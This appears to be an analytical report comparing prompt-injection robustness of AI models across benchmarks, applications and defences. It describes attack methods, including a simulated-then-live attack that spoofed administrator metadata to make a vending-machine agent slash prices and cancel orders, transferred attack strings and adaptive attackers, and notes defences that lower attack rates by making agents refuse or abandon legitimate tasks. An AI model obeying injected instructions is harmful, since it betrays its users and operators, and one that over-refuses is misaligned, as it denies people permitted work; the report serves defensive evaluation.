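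GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set. These sets are deliberately harder than GPT-Red's direct injections, on which the model failed 0.05% of the time. Wallace and colleagues add that labelling errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of their tests.

It would be a mistake to read the shortfall as a transfer gap. The strongest attacks would succeed more often than the weakest even in a familiar application. Let $A(s, c)$ be the success rate of attacks of strength $s$ in context $c$. The difference between strong attacks in a new context and weak attacks in an old one has two parts:

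$$A(\text{strong}, \text{new}) - A(\text{weak}, \text{old}) = \underbrace{A(\text{strong}, \text{new}) - A(\text{strong}, \text{old})}_{\text{transfer}} + \underbrace{A(\text{strong}, \text{old}) - A(\text{weak}, \text{old})}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

Suppose weak attacks succeed 5% of the time in the old context, while strong attacks succeed 30% of the time there and 40% in the new one. The difference between weak attacks in the old context and strong attacks in the new one is 35 points, but only 10 of them come from the change of context. With other numbers, the change of context could account for most of the difference.

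Wallace and colleagues show that GPT-5.6 became more resistant to the attacks in the held-out sets during training, although it had never seen those attacks. Training in some applications therefore helped in others, but it is unknown how much of the benefit of direct training this achieved. To measure that for coding, OpenAI would need to run the same coding attacks on a version of GPT-5.6 that had trained on attacked coding tasks. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

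All the held-out attacks described so far came from GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks. To test robustness to other attackers, Wallace and colleagues replayed the human-written attacks from the later Gray Swan Arena competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though one was first misgraded as a success. But those attacks were fixed, and people had written them to beat earlier models. GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks, succeeded just under 4% of the time in the same scenarios.

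### From recipes to agents

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about transfer for Meta-SecAlign, the method they developed. They say its protection extends to agents that call tools and browse the web, even though its training data contains no agent tasks. The training examples are ordinary instructions with another instruction pasted into the accompanying data, like the question about yoga that interrupts a recipe request.

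The results against fixed attacks support the claim that robustness carries over. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a set of instruction-following tests fairly close to the training data. The rate also fell from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, a benchmark of tool-using agents, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. On Qwen3.6-27B, training reduced the AgentDojo rate from 26.7% to 2.2%.

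The evidence on browsing is more limited. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, training reduced the share of attacks that achieved their full goal from 2.4% to zero, but the low starting rate left little room for improvement. The share of attacks that got the agent to start the attacker's task, whether or not it finished, is more informative. It fell from 20.2% to 1.2%.

The model's robustness carried over to injections in new positions. In training, the injections always came at the beginning or end of the data. Chen and colleagues also tested the model on 11,000 news articles, each with 2 to 10 injections blended into the text, all with the same goal. The injections' success rate fell from 52.9% to zero.

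The model is much less robust against attackers who adapt, but poor transfer explains little of this. GCG, a gradient-based attack, succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model 47.1% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instruction-following tasks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The two attacks had different budgets and access, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure a transfer gap. But the AlpacaFarm result shows that the model was already vulnerable to a strong attacker on the kind of task it had trained on, so it had little adaptive robustness to carry over.

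A different team, Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich, tested the same model with AutoInject, their attacker trained by reinforcement learning. On a set of hard AgentDojo tasks, AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time, while the best of six handwritten attack templates succeeded 3.1% of the time and the other five never did. A developer who tested transfer only with the templates would have concluded that the protection carried over almost perfectly.

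Meta-SecAlign trains only on text, and its developers acknowledge that an adaptive attack using images has succeeded against their version of Qwen3.6-27B. They haven't tested attacks that spread injections that reinforce each other across several untrusted messages.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions can also make it ignore its user's instructions in conversations unlike the training examples. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested a SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 conversations in which the user gave three unrelated instructions, one per turn. The model without SecAlign followed 97% to 100% of them. The SecAlign version sometimes kept answering an earlier instruction, or treated a later one as data for it. The paper's hypothesis is that SecAlign learned patterns specific to its single-turn training examples.

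Transfer to a new kind of attack is different from transfer to a new application. *ToolHazard* (2026) builds simulated tool environments and plants attacks in them. It trained a model on three attack strategies and tested it on three others, including attacks that unfold over several turns. Training reduced the success rate of those other attacks from 37.2% to 26.9%. Training on all six strategies did only slightly better, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain most of the attacks that still worked. The training seems limited even against attacks it covers.

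### Attacks that carry over

Transfer also benefits attackers who can't practise on a company's product, because they can prepare an attack on another model or task and hope it works on the product. The ETH Zürich team tested this by optimising attack strings against GPT-5-nano on five banking tasks and then using them unchanged elsewhere.

They ran two tests. One kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the user's request across 16 banking tasks. The other used eight new pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal from all four parts of AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of users' tasks the model completed during the attacks with new goals, followed in brackets by the share it completed without an attack.

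| Target model | Same goal, other banking tasks | New goals and tasks | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% | 37.5% (75.0%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% | 24.2% (50.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% | 33.3% (50.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% | 6.7% (50.0%) |

Attacks unexpectedly succeeded more often on new goals. With only eight pairings, the most likely explanation is that some of the new goals were easier, so the two middle columns aren't comparable. On GPT-5-nano itself, the strings succeeded in 10.0% of trials with new goals. The strings evidently exploit something that several models share, and one recurring nonsense pattern worked on as many as 70 pairings on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

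When AutoInject can train against its target, it learns to leave the user's task intact, which makes the attack hard to notice. Attack strings reused on other models often made the user's task fail, most severely on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Transferred attacks are probably easier to detect, because a user whose assistant fails to do its job may well look into why.

A trained attacker model carries over better than a fixed string, since it can write a new attack for each situation. Yin and colleagues trained theirs only on GitHub tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, and tested it on AgentDojo. With ten attempts per case, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 29.9% of cases, while AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded. The attacker's success rate ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on Slack tasks.

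Such differences can't be due only to the attacker being better at attacking some applications than others. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker's ten-attempt success rate was 80.0% on GitHub tasks and 15.0% on shopping tasks. Against the SecOPD version of Qwen3.6-27B, which Peng and colleagues had trained to resist injection, the same attacker's rate was 80.0% on GitHub and 82.8% on shopping. The attacker could therefore handle shopping tasks, so at least part of GPT-6-Luna's stronger resistance on them comes from the model or from how its developer trained it.

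The SecOPD result also shows that a robustness claim based on one test can badly mislead a company choosing a model. Its developers reported that an attacker trained specifically against it succeeded 9.0% of the time. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 87.1% of cases without ever having trained against it. The tasks and the attacker both changed between the two tests, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered more.

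A model update gave only partial protection against an attacker trained on an earlier version. Yin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its ten-attempt success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without further training, the same attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

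### From a simulation to a vending machine

Benchmarks leave open whether an attack developed in a simulation will work on a real product. OpenAI had one in its office: a vending machine business run by an AI agent called Vendy, which the company Andon Labs produced. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, changes prices and orders new products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, along with three goals:

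- cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation and then achieved all three goals against the real agent. Its attack included invented metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Wallace and colleagues present the exercise as a test of whether an attacker can succeed with incomplete knowledge of the model and software behind a product.

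The exercise shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the live agent, but not how often this happens. It covered only one product, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how many messages GPT-Red sent to the live agent or how closely the simulation resembled it. An outsider would also have to build their own simulation, which may not be hard for a well-documented product but could be most of the work for an internal company tool.

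### Fine-tuning by the application's builder

A company that builds on a hardened model may fine-tune it, for example on its own customer-service conversations. This changes the model's weights even if the application context stays the same. The relevant measure is the attack success rate after fine-tuning minus the rate before it, in the same context and with an equally strong attacker.

The evidence on this is indirect. *MetaDefense* (2025) studies attackers who fine-tune a model to jailbreak it. In one experiment, the attacker fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on AG News, a dataset for classifying news articles by topic, then used a jailbreak that tries to control how the reply begins. With ordinary fine-tuning and no special defence, the jailbreak succeeded 41.4% of the time after 20 passes through the data, 66.6% after 50 and 74.3% after 100.

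Accuracy at sorting the news was 76.3%, 80.6% and 79.8% at the same three points. The last 50 passes therefore made the model easier to jailbreak without improving its accuracy. Five earlier defences against this kind of attack didn't help, and attacks still succeeded between 69% and 75% of the time after 100 passes. MetaDefense's own method held the success rate to 2.4%, according to its developers. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also addresses why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

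These results don't directly apply to the customer-service case. The company isn't trying to break its model, and would probably make far fewer than 100 passes through its data. Jailbreak resistance is also different from resistance to injected instructions, and fine-tuning might affect one more than the other. But the experiment shows that a model can lose protection while still scoring well on the new task.

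Another reason for caution is that later fine-tuning could undo part of Meta-SecAlign's protection, which consists of a fairly small set of changes to the original model's weights. When the method's developers scaled those changes down, moving the weights back towards the original model, the average attack success rate across six benchmarks rose. Fine-tuning on ordinary business data would not necessarily move the weights in that direction, however.

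Fine-tuning can cause damage that tests of general knowledge miss. The original SecAlign training, which fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on narrow data, left the model unable to complete most of the AgentDojo tasks it had managed before. Its score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%. Fine-tuning could also weaken injection resistance without a builder noticing, if the builder checked only general knowledge afterward.

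A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign models are publicly available. A researcher could fine-tune one on harmless data from a single application, then train an attacker against the original model and another against the fine-tuned version. Testing both versions in that application and in an unrelated one would show whether any loss of robustness was confined to the application used for fine-tuning.

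## How much does the same model's robustness vary between kinds of application?

Developers publish attack results for finished models in several kinds of application, and the results vary widely. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in coding, but on a graphical interface attackers achieved 78.6% of their goals within 200 attempts. However, Anthropic also used a different attacker in each test, which probably explains much of the gap.

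### Claude in code, browsers and desktop windows

The table combines Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 with results for the later Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card. Where the number of attempts is 1, the rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded; otherwise it is the share of goals or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models used extended thinking in every row except the two browser rows for Opus 4.6.

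| Model | Surface | Attacker | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Shade | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Shade | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Stronger version of Shade | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | Anthropic's own software | 1 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
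| Opus 4.6 | Browser | Anthropic's own software | 10 | 2.83% | 0.77% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Shade | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The Opus 4.6 results in a constrained coding environment and a graphical interface came from different attacks, because Gray Swan had replaced its original computer-use attacker with a stronger one. An earlier VentureBeat article incorrectly described them as results of "that same attack" in both settings.

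Anthropic also reports the original attacker's success rates against models with standard thinking, which allows a closer comparison. Each cell below gives the success rate without safeguards, first for one attempt and then within 200 attempts.

| Model | Coding | Computer use, original attacker | Computer use, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0%, 0% | 0.29%, 7.14% | 20.0%, 85.7% |
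| Opus 4.5 | 0.7%, 17.5% | 0.71%, 28.6% | 35.4%, 85.7% |

Against the original attacker, the models look about equally robust in coding and computer use. A single attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 0.7% of the time in both. The success rates within 200 attempts are higher for computer use, but the tests were small. The percentages suggest 40 goals in coding and 14 in computer use. If so, the attacker achieved none of the 40 coding goals and one of the 14 computer-use goals against Opus 4.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger attacker achieved 12 of the 14 computer-use goals.

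Shade may not have been equally good at attacking coding agents and desktop agents, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the comparison does make the 0% in coding less impressive, because the original computer-use attacker also scored 0% against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Even against the same attacker, no successes on 40 goals would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

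Willison reports that members of the public made about 6,000 attempts to trick an email assistant running Opus 4.6 into leaking a secret, and none succeeded. The assistant's instructions were never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out because of something in an email. The public may also have been a weaker attacker than Shade, so the challenge doesn't show that email is safer than a graphical interface.

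Claude's resistance to harmful requests from users also varies between kinds of application. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse, including small contributions to work on chemical weapons, through graphical interfaces. Anthropic largely agrees with an assessment by Opus 4.5 that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse such requests in conversation but had not fully extended this to tool use. These findings concern malicious users, not hidden instructions.

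### Safeguards can reverse the order

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was far more vulnerable in a browser than in coding. Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks by a factor of about 60 in the browser and about three in coding, which left the model less vulnerable in the browser than in coding.

Many products lack these safeguards. VentureBeat says the 0.5% figure applies to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own products, and that models accessed through Anthropic's API come without those safeguards. The 31.5% figure is more relevant to a company building its own browser agent through the API, at least until it adds its own protections.

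The browser figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic changed the test. Opus 4.6 faced an automated attacker in 389 scenarios, while Opus 4.8 faced professional red-teamers in 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.29% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. On the newer test, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview.

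An earlier revision of the browser test raised the attack success rate for one model and lowered it for another. Anthropic first published rates of 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5, both without safeguards. It then added newer and more varied web environments and reduced the number of attempts per environment from 100 to 10. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to between 16% and 20%, depending on its thinking mode, and Opus 4.5's fell to between 5% and 6%. A weaker or stronger attacker would probably have moved both rates in the same direction, so the choice of environments may matter.

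A newer model isn't necessarily more robust in every kind of application. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 in coding. Anthropic then reported that Opus 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing.

### OpenAI's direct and indirect tests

OpenAI's recent headline figures separate direct from indirect injection instead of listing each surface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 Sol figures in the first two rows below. The other rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with robustness scores converted to failure rates.

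| Test | Attacks and unit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | GPT-Red, average per attack | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injection | GPT-Red, average per attack | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Coding, computer use and tool use | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Browsing with access to a message board | Instructions planted on the board, share of runs in which the model found it | 52% | 0% |

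The last row comes from a test that OpenAI classes under alignment, but it fits the definition of indirect injection. The model has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted about 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, followed the board's instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so that figure is not an estimate of ordinary risk. Even so, the model's resistance to GPT-Red poorly predicted its behaviour in this test.

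GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, followed the board's instructions in 11% of such runs. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in the GPT-Red tests. That would be a failure rate of 2.87% on indirect attacks, hundreds of times the rate on direct ones.

The indirect figure may be unreliable. Cross took it from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card and dates the results to 7 October, but OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the card on 22 September, according to its change log. The same blog gives a score of 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which is a failure rate of 4.20%. TechRepublic reports a failure rate of 2.94% for the previous Luna, which would make the new one worse, yet OpenAI says that both new models improved substantially on their predecessors. Either one of those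 figures is wrong or OpenAI changed the test.

The gap between direct and indirect injection reflects differences in the attacker's goals and the defender's task, as well as the channel through which the text arrives. Many of OpenAI's direct attacks test whether a model keeps to a simple rule, while the indirect ones try to divert an agent in the middle of a task.

NeuralTrust, a security company, relays results from two older OpenAI tests that do compare types of application. It says GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 on attacks during function calling. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, the model resisted every attack through connectors but failed against 9% of those during function calling. OpenAI has since retired both tests, saying that recent models had saturated them.

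### One model in two products

OpenAI also sells Astra inside "dots", agents that run continuously and handle a user's email, Slack and text messages. These agents read a lot of text from strangers, so OpenAI gave them extra tests. In one, an internal version of GPT-Red wrote malicious emails, and OpenAI mixed 166 of them with 334 harmless ones in each of 100 runs. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In another, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email in response to the agent's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

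If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.1%. But they formed only 100 chains of revisions, and attempts in the same chain resemble each other. Counting chains instead gives an upper limit of about 3% on the chance that such an attacker eventually succeeds.

Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI says it mitigated these in the scenarios it retested. The remaining attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user request or advanced techniques across several surfaces. Testing surfaces one by one is seriously limited because a message in one application may set up an attack in another.

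The software around a model can also change its behaviour. When Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it interacted with the message board in 27% of the runs in which it found the board, though it never followed the harmful instructions. In dots, it never interacted with the board, probably because the instructions for dots restrict contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

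### Gray Swan's competition and tracker

Independent tests can put several models through the same attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such test, the Gray Swan Arena competition on indirect injection. Gray Swan designed it with government institutes and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had to make an agent carry out a harmful action without the user noticing. OpenAI also used the competition's scenarios to compare GPT-Red with people.

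Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, roughly 21,000 per model, and succeeded against every model. Concealing an attack matters because a user who sees an odd reply may stop the agent or undo the damage.

Successful attacks from such competitions can be reused as a fixed benchmark. OpenAI, for example, used 1,810 attacks from two competitions held in 2026. These attacks cover coding, computer use and tool use, but OpenAI reports a single average for all three, so a model could score well overall and still be weak in one of them.

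Gray Swan has since launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks for prompt injection and other problems. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

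Differences between models can therefore be as large as any between surfaces. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, which matters for companies that host a model themselves and have to supply all of its safeguards. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. If so, such passages may be hard to distinguish from the ordinary input of an agent that reads code and logs, though the tracker's overall rates aren't enough to confirm that.

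Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It also works with several developers. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's Shade attacker, and NVIDIA, whose model came last on prompt injection, helped develop 12 new benchmarks that Gray Swan is releasing.

*FrontierBreach* is a test from PromptArmor, a company that sells assessments of AI risk. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. With five attempts, the attack success rate was 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5. It was 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, far above that model's 3.77% on GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

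PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan reports a 2.5% attack success rate for the same model. The Gemini 4 models are among the most robust in both tests, which is better evidence than either test provides alone.

### What could make one surface harder to defend?

Image input is a plausible reason for a model's robustness to vary between applications. An agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface has to read text from screenshots, and Microsoft's testers found a model that refused typed requests but obeyed the same kind of request in a picture. Anthropic's browser test delivers attacks through both screenshots and page text, so it could measure the two separately, but the published results combine them. Mishra and colleagues varied the channel in controlled experiments, but used only text.

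Browser agents can also do more damage. Anthropic points out that they can visit URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker can exploit. These abilities help explain how much harm a successful attack could do, but it is less clear that they explain the success rate, since a coding agent with a terminal can also do a great deal.

Long tasks give an agent more time to lose track of what the user authorised. OpenAI tested something similar by giving dots a series of related tasks in the same environment and changing the limits along the way. Increasing the number of intermediate tasks from five to ten raised the share of runs with a moderate violation from 8.6% to 19.7%. The test had no attacker, and the violations were of the kind where the agent carried information from one task into another. An attacker could plausibly exploit the same weakness, but testing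 that would need a separate experiment.

It is also unclear how the amount of untrusted text affects robustness. The dots test exposed the agent to 166 malicious emails per run, but none succeeded, so the results don't show whether later emails were more dangerous than earlier ones.

Anthropic also varied extended thinking, and its effect depended on the kind of application. Without safeguards, it reduced the success rate of single attack attempts against Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding, but raised it from 19.0% to 41.8% in computer use. For Opus 4.6, it helped slightly in computer use. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that makes a model more robust in one application will do so in another.

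Developers may also have trained their models more heavily against attacks in coding than on graphical interfaces. That would explain why Claude does well in coding, but Anthropic doesn't publish how much of each kind of attack its training included.

The best-supported explanation for the variation is that the attackers differ between tests. A fairer experiment would keep the agent's goal and tools the same and put the same malicious text in a code file, the text of a web page and a screenshot. It would then train a separate attacker for each version with an equal budget. None of the tests above does all of this on a current commercial model.

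### Why the figures don't make a league table

Developers also differ in what they measure. VentureBeat's review of cards from spring 2026 found that Anthropic had published injection results for four surfaces and OpenAI for one. Google had published no injection rate for Gemini 3. Meta had tested its LlamaFirewall safeguards on AgentDojo, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, but this result is little evidence of how a Meta model would do without them.

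Robustness figures can also use opposite scales. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 on connectors, where higher is better, while Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is an attack success rate, where lower is better. Converting OpenAI's score gives a failure rate of 3.7%, but the two results are still hard to compare because OpenAI used known attacks and Anthropic used people who adapted their attacks to the model.

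Reported results for the same model can differ even when both come from a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark that gives GPT-5.6 Sol an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's card reports 27.0% for the same model, also on a Gray Swan benchmark and within 15 attempts. The two may have used different sets of attacks or different versions of the model. OpenAI warns that its results for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

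A gap of seven points between two measurements of one model is larger than many of the differences between rival models. For example, Opus 5 scored 2.0% in the comparison that Schneier quotes, and Astra scored 8.5% in OpenAI's card. These scores don't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as robust, because they come from separate runs and OpenAI describes its Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". On FrontierBreach, which tested both models itself, Astra did slightly better, at 7.6% compared with 10.0% for Opus 5. The margins of error there are about four points either way, so that test doesn't show which model is more robust either.

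Even within one model family, the robustness ranking can change with the benchmark. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models had lower failure rates than Sol on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but according to the comparison Schneier quotes, they were less robust than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. A company choosing between them would need to know which set of attacks is more like those its product will face. VentureBeat sensibly advises treating any surface without a published rate as untested.

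## What does hardening cost, and what can training not secure?

Researchers who hardened image classifiers came to expect adversarial training to make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI say they have avoided this with their language models. But even if hardening had no side effects, a model that resists nearly every attack would still not guarantee an application's security.

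### Does adversarial training make a model worse?

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues, which found that some settings force a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by the shape of the head, which is right 90% of the time, or by 101 faint pixel patterns, each right 60% of the time. If the patterns err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time, so ordinary training will favour the patterns.

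An attacker who can change every pixel slightly may be able to reverse all the faint patterns at once, and the vote is then right only about 2% of the time. To withstand this attacker, a classifier must rely on the shape of the head, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs drops from 98% to 90%. Better training can't recover the difference, because the attacker controls the patterns that gave the classifier its extra accuracy.

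An email assistant doesn't obviously face the same trade-off. To summarise an inbox, it has to read strangers' emails but not follow the instructions in them. Training it to ignore those instructions would make it less useful only if its job sometimes included following them.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that several papers found a small but noticeable drop in language models' performance after adversarial fine-tuning. They say their training caused no noticeable drop, and point out that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena at launch, matching other top models. LMArena ranks chatbots by having people compare their answers. The score shows that an adversarially trained model can be very good at chat, but we can't tell from it how the same model would have scored without the training. People comparing chat answers would also be unlikely to notice if the model had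 become too cautious to use an email tool.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's general capabilities and designed tasks to detect over-refusal. They report that training left all normal capabilities unaffected. OpenAI's announcement gives no scores for these tests, so it is hard to judge how small a loss they could have detected.

Experiments that vary the training itself are more informative, and they show that hardening can make a model much less useful. When Guo and colleagues left harmless lookalike tasks out of IH-Challenge, the model's score on over-refusal tests fell by about 12 points. The first SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B lost most of its ability to complete agent tasks, while the Meta-SecAlign version, with better training data, kept it. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers build the training set, and robustness doesn't require it.

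### Scoring well by doing less

Wallace and colleagues warn that a model that does less is harder to attack. A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse legitimate requests, or by making it abandon the user's task when it correctly detects an attack.

*CT0* (2026) tests guard models for an agent on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. Adding one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 23 to 13. A guard that stopped the same share of episodes at random would have cut successful attacks to about 9, so more than half of the improvement might have come from the agent doing less. With a second, more capable guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks, so a guard doesn't have to reduce task completion this much.

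AgentDojo may greatly understate how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started reading data. The data also rarely contains helpful instructions from third parties. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by making the agent stick to its first plan and ignore every instruction in the data.

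Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark in response. All 60 of its tasks require the agent to adapt its plan, and each contains at least one helpful instruction, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. They combined the tasks with attackers' goals to make 560 attack cases. The table shows some of their results, with GPT-4o as the agent in every row except the last.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate per case |
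|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool outputs | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filters tool outputs | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading any data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama-3.3-70B) | Trains the model | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

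ProtectAI allows very few attacks to succeed, but it can't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so the agent completes almost no tasks. Prompt Guard 2 does little harm when there is no attack, but during one it removes useful information along with the attack, as PromptGuard did in He et al.'s comparison with PIPETTE.

Of the defences in the table, Meta-SecAlign best balances security and usefulness. The untrained Llama model completed only 6.2% of users' tasks under attack, so it may also have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' goals. That may help explain why attacks on it succeeded only 11.9% of the time, which makes Meta-SecAlign's benefit over it look small.

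These tasks involve the same trade-off as image classifiers. When an agent needs instructions from a web page to finish its job, an attacker can imitate those instructions. The Meta-SecAlign result suggests that training can handle this without a large loss of usefulness, at least against a familiar attack. Li and colleagues used one fixed attack template and mostly older models, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them not to, which removed a protection that many real products have.

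### Why training gives no guarantee

Adversarial training uses example attacks, and nobody can list every possible attack. Shi and colleagues call Gemini 2.5's protection against unknown attack methods "unquantifiable", and add that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

Language models lack a boundary between instructions and data, and training doesn't give them one. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that teaching a model to prioritise some text, or marking other text as data, only adds the distinction on top of a technology that doesn't have it, so prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.

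Without an enforced boundary between information and orders, there is no guarantee that attacks will fail, but this doesn't determine how often they succeed. People have no such boundary either, which is partly why scams work, and companies still let their staff read email. A low failure rate might be acceptable for an agent too, depending on what an attacker could gain and how many attempts they get, since even a tiny risk adds up.

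OpenAI largely accepts this. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that deterministic guarantees are challenging. But it hopes users will eventually be able to trust an agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. David C is more cautious and advises developers to assume that an attacker who fools the model can do whatever its tools allow. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he advises them to reconsider using a language model.

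*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who says that red-teaming catches obvious failures without changing the "underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what browser agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. He agrees with OpenAI that prompt injection will remain a problem, but doubts that the agents' benefits currently justify the risk for everyday users.

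### What scaled training achieves anyway

Wallace and colleagues still make a good case for training. OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from increasingly strong attacker models, and GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each release. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

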